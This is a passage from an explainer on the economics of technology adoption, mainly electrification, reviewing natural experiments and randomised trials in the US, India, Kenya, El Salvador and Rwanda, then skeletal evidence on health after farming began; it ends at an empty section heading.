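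This is a large correction to the level of productivity, but it probably explains little of the slowdown that prompted the research. Syverson (2022) reported, in slides for a talk, that growth in output per hour slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. The 11.3 per cent gap had built up before then, so the correction also raises growth in the earlier, faster years.

The dip is also partly real, because for two years the factory's customers have 10 fewer units to use. Steam was such a small part of the economy before 1830 that its long delay in raising productivity can be explained without hidden investment.

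### Whether the lag is a law

The length of electricity's delay depended a good deal on circumstances, although many people now expect any general-purpose technology to take decades to raise productivity. Some delay seems unavoidable, because every new technology starts as a small share of the economy.

David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factory buildings. A steam-powered factory that still worked was rarely worth scrapping, so firms didn't get the full benefits of electricity until they built new factories, which many did in the boom of the 1920s. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that still used a motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962. In North Carolina, water-powered factories were slower to electrify than steam-powered ones, which Damron attributes to the money their owners had already invested in the older equipment.

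Electricity was also expensive or unavailable for a long time. In 1909 most factory motors ran on power the factories generated themselves. By 1919 most ran on power from utilities, whose large steam turbines had made electricity cheaper. Damron found that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electrified than those more than 70 kilometres away, while factories in between had no advantage. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and individual owners, largely because they had more capital.

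Skills also mattered. The new factories needed workers who could read instructions and learn a series of routines, and American high schools had expanded just before the 1920s. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them.

Countries that electrified later did it faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan also electrified quickly, with a much shorter age of steam. These countries could adopt a technology that Americans had already spent decades working out. Britain's productivity gains were still much smaller than America's. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent in 1924–37, compared with 5 per cent in American manufacturing in the 1920s.

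Lags also seem to have become shorter over time. In the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts attributes this to better science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets, and expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did. Kishtainy reads the history the same way. The trend is plausible, but it is based on only three technologies, and the figures for computing use better price data than those for the other two.

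David and Wright warned in 1999 against using the history of electricity to predict what computers would do. They argued that the history was a good reason not to give up on computers yet, but didn't show that productivity must surge. We know about the lags of steam and electricity because the gains eventually arrived, but a technology that never raises productivity also has poor early results. Disappointing productivity figures are therefore weak evidence that large gains are coming.

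### Losses before gains

A technology can ruin a trade without much effect on national productivity. If it puts half of an occupation out of work, and that occupation employs 1 per cent of the workforce, national statistics may barely change. The costs of building and reorganising also come before the gains. A delayed gain therefore does not show that the early years were harmless. Kishtainy notes that real wages stagnated in the first decades of industrialisation even as output per worker rose.

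Not everyone shared in the gains once they came. In the cotton mills Damron studied, electrification raised the pay of the best-paid men by about 4.5 per cent and of the best-paid women by about 3.5 per cent, but did not raise the pay of the lowest-paid of either sex. In other industries, electrified factories paid out a smaller share of their output in wages, although this difference was not statistically significant when Damron followed the same factories over time.

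By 1830, 61 years after Watt patented his engine, steam had added only about 1 per cent to British output per worker. Even a government determined to compensate the people steam had harmed would have had very little extra output to do it with.

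## Places that got electricity early compared with places that got it late

Electricity spread unevenly, so economists can compare places that got it early with places that got it late. This comparison is closer to a counterfactual than growth accounting, which can't show how a country would have fared without electricity. In 1930 about 85 per cent of American non-farm homes had electricity, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of farms. By 1960 nearly every farm had it. During those three decades, some farming counties had power while similar ones did not.

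### How a natural experiment works

A natural experiment compares groups that received a technology at different times for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Farm workers before | Farm workers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| County that gets power | 1,000 | 900 | −100 |
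| County still waiting | 1,200 | 1,050 | −150 |

The estimated effect of electricity is −100 − (−150), or 50 more farm workers. Farm employment fell in both counties, so looking only at the county with electricity would suggest that electricity destroyed jobs.

The estimate is right only if both counties would have lost the same number of workers without electricity. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the counties were changing in similar ways beforehand. If a power company chose the first county because its farms were already doing well, researchers would mistake that success for an effect of electricity. The estimate would also be wrong if something else that affects farm jobs, such as a new highway, arrived with the power. Finally, the first county's electricity must not have affected the second county, which is often the hardest condition to meet.

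### American farms, 1930–60

Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, studied 2,162 rural counties as more than 600 large power plants opened across the United States. Lewis and Severnini measured access to electricity by each county's distance from the nearest large plant, because farms close to a plant were more likely to get electricity. Power companies chose sites mainly for cooling water and cheap fuel, and built the plants to supply cities. A typical plant produced about ten times as much electricity as all the rural customers around it could have used, so companies are unlikely to have chosen sites because local farms were prospering.

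For every 10-mile drop in its distance to the nearest power plant, a county had about 25 more farm workers (1 per cent of the average) than it would otherwise have had, and its farm population was about 0.4 per cent higher. People were leaving farms throughout this period, so electricity slowed the decline in farm population. Manufacturing lost about 17 jobs per county, and total population and employment hardly changed. Farmland became 0.45 per cent more valuable and houses 0.5 per cent, but pay didn't measurably rise.

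Like the railway researchers, Lewis and Severnini used property values to estimate what electricity was worth. Since property values rose and pay did not, they attributed about 60 per cent of the benefit to better homes and the rest to more productive farms. A washing machine saved about nine hours of work a week, and pumped water saved a typical household a mile of walking a day. Measuring only income would have missed most of these benefits.

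They estimated that the average farm household would have given up $2,400 a year, or 24 per cent of its income, to get electricity. During the 1930s, the cost of a mile of power line fell from at least $13,500 to less than $7,200. With three farms per mile, the benefit would cover the lower cost in about a year.

The $2,400 figure is quite uncertain. Bringing a plant 10 miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by only about a third of a percentage point, so Lewis and Severnini had to multiply a small effect on land prices by nearly 300 to estimate the value of a connection. The statistical error in the land-price effect alone gives a range of roughly $400 to $4,300 a year. But even at $400, three farms would cover the cost of a mile of line in six years, so we can be fairly confident that the lines were worth building.

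The Rural Electrification Administration, a New Deal agency, paid for many of these lines through low-interest loans to farmers' cooperatives, and the number of farm homes with electricity doubled within five years. Kitchens and Fishback (2013), in *Flip the Switch*, tracked counties through the 1930s and found that the loans raised crop output and helped prevent falls in land values. Effects outside farming were much smaller, as Lewis and Severnini also found. Cooperatives had to apply for the loans, so the counties that got them may already have been better organised. Borrowers repaid nearly all the money, and the programme cost taxpayers relatively little.

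### Factory jobs and a lead that lasted

Electricity seems to have had the opposite effect on farm jobs a generation earlier. *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, 2020) studied men's occupations from 1910 to 1940. Companies tended to build power lines where they expected customers, so simply comparing places with and without lines would be misleading. The study instead used hydroelectric potential, which depends on the terrain and determines how cheaply a company can build and run a dam. After about 1920, high-voltage lines could carry power from remote dams, so places near good sites got lines largely because of their geography.

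In the average county, electrification raised the share of men working as operatives, mostly semi-skilled factory workers, by 3.5 percentage points and cut the share working as farmers by 2.9 points. These results differ from Lewis and Severnini's, probably because factories electrified first and only a third of farming had electricity by 1940. Electricity therefore drew men into factories before it did much to make farms more productive or farmhouses more comfortable.

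Gaggl and colleagues then used these county results to estimate that electricity accounted for 54 per cent of the national rise in operatives and 26 per cent of the fall in farmers. These national estimates are less reliable because, as with the railways, some counties may have gained at the expense of others. The researchers argue that most of the shift out of farming happened within regions rather than through migration between them, but a factory with cheap power can take customers from a distant competitor even if no worker moves.

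This problem could account for the whole estimated effect in the invented counties above. Suppose each county would have lost 125 farm workers without electricity, and 25 then moved from the waiting county to the one with power. The estimated effect is still 50 jobs, although the two counties together have the same number of farm workers as they would have had without electricity.

The same problem affects Lewis and Severnini's most striking result. They compared counties that gained most of their access to power by 1940 with similar ones that gained it between 1940 and 1960. The two groups' populations had grown at similar rates before 1930, and both had electricity everywhere by 1960. Yet the early counties' lead in population kept growing, from about 3 per cent in 1960 to 15 per cent in 2000. By then they also had 18 per cent more jobs.

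Many of the early counties near cities became suburbs. Their populations grew while their farmland shrank by about a fifth relative to that of late counties. New residents attracted shops and builders, which in turn attracted more residents. This is good evidence that a temporary head start can shape where people live for decades, but much weaker evidence that early electrification made the country richer, since many of these people would otherwise have lived in a different county.

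### Coal plants and infant deaths

Much of the electricity came from coal. American electricity output rose sevenfold between 1938 and 1962, and power companies' share of the country's coal use rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The companies did little to control the smoke. Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2016), in *Canary in a Coal Mine*, studied how this expansion affected infant mortality, which reflects both the harm from polluted air and the benefits of electricity. Babies respond quickly to changes in either, and they have no earlier years of exposure to confuse the results.

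Clay and colleagues collected records of 270 coal plants that opened in those years and more than 1,000 generating units added to existing plants. They matched the records to annual infant death rates for about 2,000 counties.

The first method compared counties within 30 miles of a new plant with counties 30 to 90 miles away, before and after the plant opened. The 30-mile cutoff was based on a pollution model in which sulphates, fine particles formed from the plants' sulphur dioxide, fell sharply at about that distance. Infant death rates in the two groups had followed similar paths before construction began. The second method tracked all coal-fired capacity within 30 miles of each county, including units added to old plants. These additions made up more than 80 per cent of new capacity, so the second method covered many more changes in capacity and could be used to estimate how the effect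 varied over time.

The table shows the estimated change in infant deaths per 1,000 births. "Low access" counties were in the bottom half for the share of homes with electricity in 1940, and "high access" counties were in the top half.

| | New plant within 30 miles | Each 100 megawatts added within 30 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All counties | +0.61 | +0.19 |
| Low access | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| High access | +0.94 | +0.20 |
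| Before 1950 | – | −0.09 |
| After 1950 | – | +0.12 |
| First plant open less than 10 years | – | −0.12 |
| First plant open 10 years or more | – | +0.21 |

A new plant raised infant mortality nearby by about 2 per cent on average. The average opening added about 255 megawatts, so the first method's estimate is 0.24 deaths per 100 megawatts, fairly close to the second method's 0.19.

All of the average increase came from high-access counties. New plants polluted the air about as much wherever they opened, but they could do more good where many homes still lacked power. In low-access counties, every 100 megawatts raised the share of homes with electricity by 1.6 percentage points, and the shares with running water and with modern stoves by about 0.4 points each. Water pumps and refrigerators made it easier to keep food and bottles clean, and electric lights and modern stoves reduced indoor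 smoke.

Several other results support this explanation. In low-access counties, new coal capacity had a more favourable effect on infant mortality in states where diarrhoea and related illness caused a larger share of infant deaths. The same was true where more families cooked with coal. Counties downwind of new plants fared worse than others. Hydroelectric plants, which supplied electricity without smoke, reduced infant mortality.

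Migration could account for some of the difference between counties. In low-access counties, new capacity slightly raised the share of residents who were white or had finished high school, two groups with lower infant mortality. Clay and colleagues estimate that these population changes explain 9 to 19 per cent of the difference between low- and high-access counties. Rents followed the same pattern as health, rising by about 0.5 per cent for every 100 megawatts of new capacity in low-access counties and falling by about 0.6 per cent in high-access ones.

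During the first ten years after a county's first power plant opened, added generating capacity reduced infant deaths. After that it increased them, because most nearby homes already had electricity (94 per cent of American homes did by 1950) and more capacity brought mainly more smoke. A technology's good early record is therefore limited evidence that expanding it further will also do good. Factory electrification followed the opposite pattern, with the costs coming first and the gains later.

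These results measure the effect of adding coal plants, so they do not show that electricity was bad for infants overall. The first plants in an area seem to have saved lives. Even in low-access counties, where the measured effect was zero, smoke probably killed some babies while clean water saved others, and they were not necessarily in the same families. The study leaves out adults, including older people, who are especially sensitive to polluted air.

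Power companies could have avoided much of the harm at the time by installing baghouses, fabric filters that trap particles before they leave the chimney. Baghouses were already in use by the middle of the century. Clay and colleagues estimate that filters on all 270 plants would have prevented 1,781 of the roughly 100,000 American infant deaths each year. The filters would have cost about $170,000 per life saved, far less than the $1 million at which economists estimate people of the period valued a life. Coal power with filters would have kept nearly all the benefits. The United States took several decades to restrict power plant emissions.

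### Indian villages since 2005

Electrification has brought less consistent returns in poorer countries. In 2005 India began a programme that eventually reached more than 400,000 villages. *Out of the darkness and into the light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2022) used two features of the programme to estimate its effects.

In the programme's first phase, only villages containing a neighbourhood of at least about 300 people were eligible. Burlig and Preonas therefore compared single-neighbourhood villages just above the cutoff with ones just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. A village of 295 people should be much like one of 305 except in eligibility. The government used population counts from 2001, four years before it announced the programme, so villages could not have inflated their numbers to qualify.

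This comparison is convincing, but it applies only to villages of about 300 people. To study larger ones, Burlig and Preonas compared districts that received funds in the first wave, from 2005 to 2008, with those that got them later or not at all. This requires a stronger assumption, because first-wave districts were poorer and only 46 per cent of their households used electricity beforehand, compared with 66 per cent in second-wave districts. Burlig and Preonas adjusted for differing trends and found little sign that the two groups had been diverging before the programme.

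Near the cutoff, the programme brought commercial power to about 1 in 13 eligible villages that lacked it, and satellites recorded brighter nights. Three to five years later, spending per person had risen by at most 2 per cent. But the programme gave most of these villages only a little more electricity than they already had. When Burlig and Preonas scaled up these results to estimate the effect of electrifying a village fully, they could rule out only gains above 26 per cent.

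They then compared benefits with costs over 20 years. Full electrification returned 0 per cent a year in villages of 300 people, 13 per cent in villages of 1,000 and 33 per cent in villages of 2,000. Governments often require such projects to return 10 to 12 per cent. Larger villages share the cost of a line among more people, and they were the only ones where businesses grew. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Expanding Electricity Access Doesn't Always Increase Wealth, Study Finds* reports that spending per person doubled in villages of about 2,000. That figure comes from the weaker comparison, and its margin of error includes a tripling.

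Spending doesn't always reflect improvements in daily life, just as income didn't on American farms. Preonas told the University of Maryland that a connection may improve village life in ways the study was not designed to measure. Burlig and Preonas also calculated consumer surplus, the most that households would have paid for their electricity minus what they did pay. This should include some of the value of light in the evening, and the costs still exceeded the benefits in small villages. But poor households can't pay much for anything, so consumer surplus probably understates how much electricity improves their lives.

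Power lines were worth their cost in rural America, even though farms there were much more spread out than homes in an Indian village of 300 people. Lewis and Severnini suggest that credit may explain part of the difference. Federal programmes in the 1930s helped American households borrow to wire their homes and buy appliances. Without appliances, a connection provides little more than light.

Benefits could also take longer than five years to appear. *Long-term gains from electrification* (van de Walle et al.) followed households in rural India for 17 years and found significant gains in consumption among those that got electricity, and signs of gains among their neighbours without it. In Rwanda, however, Masselus (2024) found that connected households used as little electricity in 2022 as in 2013. Only 23 per cent owned any appliance besides a lamp, phone or radio. A randomised trial in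 Kenya also found small benefits and large costs. Electricity's value depends on which appliances people can afford, and they may not be able to afford more even after many years.

### Effects that reach both groups

Comparisons between places miss any effect the places share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smoke from a coal plant causes 1 extra infant death per 1,000 births within 30 miles and 0.4 between 30 and 90 miles away. Comparing the two areas gives a difference of 0.6, which understates the harm nearby and leaves out the harm further away.

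Benefits also spread across county lines. When Clay and colleagues excluded counties 30 to 60 miles from a plant, the estimated harm was somewhat smaller, which suggests that people in those counties had also gained from the electricity. Factories with cheap power sell goods across the country, and an invention made in an electrified city is eventually useful everywhere. County comparisons leave out most of these national gains, so they can understate electricity's benefits as well as its harms.

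Local measures can overstate the benefit of taller chimneys. Clay and colleagues estimate that chimneys at least 200 metres high would have saved 1,709 infants a year, almost as many as filters. But filters capture soot, while a tall chimney mostly spreads pollution over a wider area, so some of the apparent improvement would have come from moving the harm further away.

Carbon dioxide is the extreme case because it mixes through the whole atmosphere. A coal plant in Ohio warms its own county, the county next door and a village in India by about the same amount, so comparing those places would show no effect however large the damage was. Much of the damage also comes decades after the plant opens, and much of it falls on people in other countries. Neither Lewis and Severnini's comparison of benefits with the cost of power lines nor the count of infant deaths includes the damage from warming.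 The problem continues as more countries electrify. *Electrification and development* (Chakravorty and Pelli, 2021) points out that connecting the nearly one billion people still without grid power would cause pollution even if the plants burned natural gas instead of coal.

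## Randomised trials of electricity connections

Places that got electricity early may have differed from the rest in ways that researchers can't see. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot who gets the technology, so the groups should differ only by chance. Nobody ran such a trial for steam engines or railways, and governments rarely agree to put power lines in random places. Once a line is nearby, though, researchers can offer randomly chosen households a cheaper connection and compare them with the others.

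### Kenyan households offered cheaper connections

For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2019), Lee, Miguel and Wolfram worked with a government agency in 150 communities in western Kenya. Each community consisted of the homes within 600 metres of a transformer, which lowers the voltage of grid power for local use. The agency had brought power to most of the country's rural schools, clinics and market centres, but about 95 per cent of homes in these communities had no connection. A connection usually cost $398, in a region where most people had incomes below $1,000 a year.

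In 2014 the researchers chose 2,289 unconnected households, about 15 per community, and drew lots to decide which communities would get a discount. Households had eight weeks to accept, and the offer included basic wiring with one light socket and two power outlets.

| Price | Communities | Households | Share that accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $398 (no discount) | 75 | 1,150 | 1.3% |
| $284 | 25 | 380 | 7.1% |
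| $171 | 25 | 379 | 23.7% |
| Free | 25 | 380 | about 96% |

The Kenyan government had expected many more households to connect at $171, the price it later chose for a national programme.

Newly connected households used very little electricity. By the second follow-up survey they averaged 10.8 kilowatt-hours a month, enough to run one 15-watt bulb continuously, while households in Nairobi averaged 190.

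The two surveys, about 16 and 32 months after connection, showed no detectable effect on what households owned or consumed, on their health or on children's test scores. An index of the main economic outcomes showed an average gain of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12, so a large gain is unlikely but a small one is possible. Connected people did report working somewhat longer hours and being more satisfied with life. The greater satisfaction could be a real benefit that the other measures missed, or people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

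### What a connection was worth and what it cost

For a free connection, consumer surplus is the most a household would have paid, which we can estimate roughly from the take-up figures. Since 7.1 per cent of households accepted at $284 and 23.7 per cent at $171, about 16.6 per cent valued a connection at between those prices. The table assumes that values are spread evenly within each range and that demand above $398 continues along the same line.

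| Share of households | Most they would pay | Average in the group | Contribution to the average for all households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | $398 or more | $411 | $5 |
| 5.8% | $284 to $398 | $341 | $20 |
| 16.6% | $171 to $284 | $228 | $38 |
| 73% | up to $171 | $86 | $62 |
| Total | | | $125 |

Lee and colleagues calculated a slightly higher figure, $147 per household.

The connections in the trial cost $1,226 each on average. Connecting a whole community would lower the average to an estimated $739, because neighbours would share poles and lines. For a typical community of about 85 households, the total cost would be $62,618 and the total consumer surplus $12,421, a loss of about $50,000, or $593 per household. The cost figures exclude the transformer, which typically cost more than $21,000, because it was already there. A village without one would need even larger benefits to justify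 the expense.

As a check, the researchers also estimated consumer surplus from how much electricity people used, instead of from what they would pay for a connection. A household using 10 kilowatt-hours a month would gain between $98 and $293 over the life of the connection, depending on how sharply its use would fall if power became more expensive. A household using the Nairobi average would gain at least $1,857, well above the cost, so whether a connection is a good investment can depend on how much electricity the household uses.

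*Experimental Evidence on the Demand for and Costs of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2016), the first version of the study, concluded that connecting homes "may reduce social welfare" because consumer surplus was far below cost at every price. The 2019 version refers to "social surplus" instead, explaining that surplus counts every dollar equally, whereas a claim about social welfare would require a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's. The abstract of the version published in 2020 omits the claim of a possible loss and reports only low consumer surplus and no meaningful medium-run effects.

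The more cautious wording is justified, because consumer surplus understates how much a connection matters to people who can't pay much. But that is a weak argument for subsidising connections, since a household that values one at $147 would presumably much rather have the $739 in cash. The subsidy makes more sense if connections bring benefits that parents don't take into account, such as higher earnings for their children many years later. The trial found no sign of such benefits in children's test scores.

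### Cleaner air in El Salvador

A trial in northern El Salvador found a large benefit. The government was extending the grid and paid for installation up to the meter, but households had to pay for wiring and a safety certificate costing about $100. The economists Manuel Barron and Maximo Torero randomly assigned 200 households a voucher for 20 per cent off the certificate, 200 a voucher for 50 per cent off, and 100 no voucher.

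Families without electricity often lit their homes with kerosene lamps, which give off fine particles that get deep into the lungs. Barron and Torero (2017) found in *Household electrification and indoor air pollution* that, two years after the power arrived, overnight levels of these particles were 66 per cent lower in homes that had been offered vouchers for a connection. The share of children under six with acute respiratory infections was 8 to 14 percentage points lower in those homes.

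The fall in smoke is surprisingly large for such a small change in connections. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), the American aid agency that funded the programme, reports in *Expanding rural electrification in El Salvador* (2016) that vouchers raised the share of households with a formal connection by only 11 to 19 percentage points. For smoke to fall by two-thirds on average, either those extra households had been producing most of it or others had got power informally. Barron and Torero also monitored the air in only 141 of the 500 homes, according to their 2015 draft. We can be more confident that electricity reduced smoke than that it reduced it by two-thirds.

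There were also signs of economic gains, mainly for women. *Household Electrification and Labor Supply* (Barron and Torero, 2020) reports that the vouchers led more women to work outside farming and run businesses from home, and that the effects persisted four years after the study began. Men's work hardly changed. MCC notes that many connected households bought refrigerators and blenders, which they could use to make things to sell. MCC's evidence on household income was mixed, and the estimated gain from the vouchers was not statistically significant.

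### Why trials and historical comparisons disagree

Some of the large gains in non-randomised studies may not be real. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019), a review of this research, discusses a well-known study of South Africa by the economist Taryn Dinkelman. Power lines cost more to build on steep land, so Dinkelman used slope to estimate the effect of electrification. She estimated that it raised women's employment by at least 9 percentage points from a starting level of 7 per cent. But steep land also makes roads more expensive, and other researchers later found that slope was related to employment even in areas without electricity, so some of the apparent benefit of power may have come from roads. The American studies that used dam sites or distance from power plants also depend on geography affecting outcomes only through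 electricity.

Trials and historical studies also measure different things. In the Kenyan trial, communities with and without discounts all had transformers, and nearby schools and market centres often had power. Both groups shared any benefit from these, so the trial measured the value of connecting homes where the grid had already arrived. Many historical studies measured the effect of the grid itself, including its effect on factories. Brazil expanded its transmission lines from 2,359 kilometres in 1950 to 167,443 in 2000 and built power stations to supply them. Economists who compared whole Brazilian counties found large gains, which included those from electrified businesses, schools and clinics.

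This is probably the most important difference. The Kenyan results are good evidence about the effect of connecting one more household in a poor area, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to subsidise connections. Because of this difference, they are not an estimate of what electricity has done for the world.

Benefits to neighbours could widen the gap further. People without power can charge a phone or watch television next door, and a study of connected homes alone will miss this. Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,328 other households in the Kenyan communities and found no convincing sign of such benefits, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out.

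### Income, appliances and reliable power

When the United States began its rural electrification programme in 1935, its income per person was about eight times that of Kenya or India at the start of their recent programmes. American families could also get loans to buy appliances. Lee and colleagues used their trial to test whether such differences matter.

Nearly all the households that most valued a connection accepted one at $171. Comparing the $171 communities with those that got no discount therefore shows how electricity affected these households. The communities offered free connections contained both these households and others that would connect only if it cost them little or nothing. The researchers knew roughly how many of each there were, so they could also work out the effect on the second group.

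The keener households owned 83 per cent more types of appliance because they were connected, while the others bought no more than they would have without power. The keener households also seemed to gain more in employment and health, although most of those differences could be due to chance. Before the trial they had earned about twice as much a month as the others, and 32 per cent had bank accounts, compared with 15 per cent.

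Wealth may not fully explain this, because when the researchers sorted households directly by education, income and similar measures, the top quarter did not gain noticeably more. Willingness to pay may partly reflect ambition or a business opportunity that a survey doesn't record. Outside circumstances matter too. The review cites work by Robert Fetter and Faraz Usmani on the Indian programme that Burlig and Preonas studied. They found that electrification created more non-farm jobs in villages where the price of guar, a local crop, was booming.

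A technology's value therefore depends heavily on what else people already have. For electricity, that includes appliances, customers and enough income to pay for power, so the benefits may go mainly to people who are already better off. The review warns that extending the grid could increase inequality in poor rural areas.

Lack of credit accounts for some of the low demand in Kenya. When Lee and colleagues asked households whether they would pay $171 for a connection, 58 per cent said yes. That fell to 27 per cent if they had to pay within six weeks, close to the 24 per cent who accepted the real offer. Hypothetical offers of loans raised the average stated value of a connection to about $744, roughly the cost per household of connecting everyone. The researchers distrusted those answers because people were almost as likely to accept expensive loans as cheap ones. Free connections removed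 the need to borrow for the connection itself but still had little effect, though many families may have been unable to afford appliances.

The service was poor as well. Households waited 188 days on average for power after completing their paperwork. In just over a year, about a fifth of the transformers had long blackouts, averaging four months. Contractors put up 21 per cent fewer poles than the designs called for, so some of the money probably went missing.

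The researchers estimated what would happen if incomes grew by 3 per cent a year for 30 years, households could borrow easily, blackouts and delays ended, and contractors stopped overcharging. No single change would eliminate the loss, but all of them together would turn it into a gain of $83 per household. The gain is small given how many improvements it requires, which suggests that many countries should wait for incomes to rise before connecting every home, or connect businesses first.

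### Ten years later in Rwanda

Thirty-two months may be too short for people to buy appliances and start businesses, and some of the gains in rural America took decades to appear. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, returned to 41 communities that had received grid power up to a decade earlier. Their study was not randomised and had no comparison group without grid power, so it could show how people used electricity but not how they would have fared without it.

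The researchers found no sign that electricity use grows with time. Connected households used 8.1 kilowatt-hours a month on average, even less than connected households in Kenya, and half used 4 or less. Among the 174 surveyed households they found in the electricity company's records, purchases peaked in the first years after connection and then declined. Average use among 147,074 rural households across the country was also low and did not grow. Only 4.5 per cent of connected households in the survey used an appliance to earn money. Some communities had gained a welder or a copy shop, but just 9 per cent of tailors had an electric sewing machine.

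Credit and reliability explain less here than in Kenya. A household close to the line could connect for $93, and an earlier draft, *10 Years After* (Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, 2024), adds that it could pay in instalments. In the same survey, 79 per cent rated their supply good or excellent. Yet 18 per cent of homes beside the lines still had no connection, and about half of all homes in the communities had none.

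*Rural electrification a decade on* (2026), the researchers' summary, reports that electricity made life more comfortable but had little effect on incomes or jobs. The alternatives to a connection had also improved. In El Salvador, connections replaced kerosene lamps, but in Rwanda they rarely would, because homes without one now mostly use battery-powered LED torches, solar lamps or candles. Masselus and colleagues think cheap home solar systems could supply most of the electricity that the connected households use.

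## Wages, health and death rates under farming and early industry

Critics say farming and early industry left ordinary people hungrier, sicker or poorer for generations. That would be worse than the result of grid connections in Rwanda, which did little for some families' incomes but didn't leave them worse off. Nobody could run a trial on farming or early industry, so the evidence comes from skeletons, pay records and death registers.

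### What farming did to height, teeth and bones

Farming began about 12,000 years ago in the Middle East, and other peoples later adopted it or developed it independently. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that in the 1980s researchers compared skeletons from before and after the adoption of farming and found that farmers were usually shorter and had more signs of bone disease. Early farmers ate a narrower range of foods and could starve if a harvest failed, and infections spread more easily in permanent villages.

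Later research has mostly supported this. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found falling height in 14 separate analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some other places height hardly changed, and in a few it rose.

But height also depends on genes, which explain about 80 per cent of the variation within many modern populations. This matters a lot in Europe, where farming arrived largely with migrants. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated from ancient DNA that European hunter-gatherers were genetically predisposed to be tall, and that the farmers who followed them were much less so. The farmers could therefore have been shorter without being less healthy.

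Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes and health on height. They estimated the heights of 167 Europeans who lived between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago from their limb bones, and compared these with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to their predicted heights, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.82 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4 per cent of the time.

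The genetic prediction explained only 8 per cent of the variation in height among these skeletons, so some of the gap could still be genetic. When the researchers also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres, and a gap that large would arise by chance 12 per cent of the time. That adjustment probably goes too far, because it partly counts the same genes twice. The sample was also small, with 23 hunter-gatherers and 46 Neolithic people. An earlier study of more than 1,000 skeletons found that the two groups were about the same height. Farming probably did stunt early European farmers, but by less than the 10 centimetres or so that some older comparisons suggested.

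Teeth and skulls can also show whether someone was ill or malnourished as a child. A tooth that stops growing properly for a while is left with a band of thin enamel, and infection or a poor diet can make the top of the skull or the roof of the eye socket porous. Of 18 Neolithic people whose skulls were complete enough to check for all three marks, 14 had at least one. But so did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had largely recovered. Only five of the complete skulls were from before farming, too few for a useful comparison.

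### Why healthier people can leave sicker-looking skeletons

The marks on a skeleton may be misleading, because bone takes time to react to disease and a person has to survive an illness for a while before it leaves a mark. The anthropologist James Wood and colleagues called this the osteological paradox in 1992, and *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews it.

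Suppose that 50 of every 100 children in each of two villages catch the same disease. In the first village, 40 of them die within weeks, before lesions form on their bones, and 10 survive with lesions. In the second, 10 die quickly and 40 survive with lesions. An archaeologist who digs up both cemeteries will find lesions on 10 per cent of the first village's skeletons and 40 per cent of the second's, although the second village was much healthier.

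Bone lesions can be an unreliable sign of poor health. In medieval London, people with healed lesions tended to live longer than their neighbours, while people with active lesions died sooner. Enamel defects seem more reliable, at least among the Ancestral Puebloans of the American Southwest, where people who had them died younger.

The paradox also affects height. Stunted children lower the average height of adults only if they survive to adulthood. If stored grain kept more weak children alive, farmers could have been shorter on average because fewer of them died young. This seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since disease also spread in crowded villages, but researchers can't rule it out from skeletons alone. McFadden and colleagues suggest simulating whole populations to see which histories could have produced a given cemetery.

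### More people with less food each

Farming can produce far more food and still leave each person with less. In pre-industrial England, population growth cancelled the gains from better ploughs. It could have left early farmers with a lower standard of living than before they farmed, because settled women have children closer together. *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* describes this pattern in India, where settled life favoured population growth while defects in tooth enamel show that children's growth was faltering.

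Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a valley provides 100 hunter-gatherers with 1,000 baskets of food a year, or 10 each, and that at this level births just balance deaths. Then some families start to farm. At first they have more than 10 baskets each, and more of their children survive. Because births are now closer together, the population keeps growing until food falls to 9 baskets each. If the farmed valley yields 9,000 baskets, it ends up with 1,000 people, ten times as many as before, each with 10 per cent less food.

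Farming gave the first families in the valley more to eat, so no family made a mistake by taking it up. By the time everyone had less, they couldn't go back, because hunting and gathering would have fed only a tenth of them. Total welfare may have risen, but the average person was worse off.

The loss of height seems to have lasted for thousands of years. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) studied 407 adults from Central and Southeast Europe and described 6,000 years of gradual recovery. The main estimates from Marciniak and colleagues imply that people had regained about half the lost height by the Copper Age, 70 per cent by the Bronze Age and 86 per cent by the Iron Age, more than 4,000 years after the earliest farmers in the sample. The Iron Age figure comes from only seven skeletons.

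These durations are very uncertain. With the stricter adjustment for ancestry, people after the Neolithic were only 0.38 centimetres taller than Neolithic people, relative to the height their genes predict, so there was hardly any recovery whose timing could be estimated. The decline may not have started with farming. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that body size and diet in the central Mediterranean changed for millennia both before and after farming began.

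### The dispute over living standards since 1500

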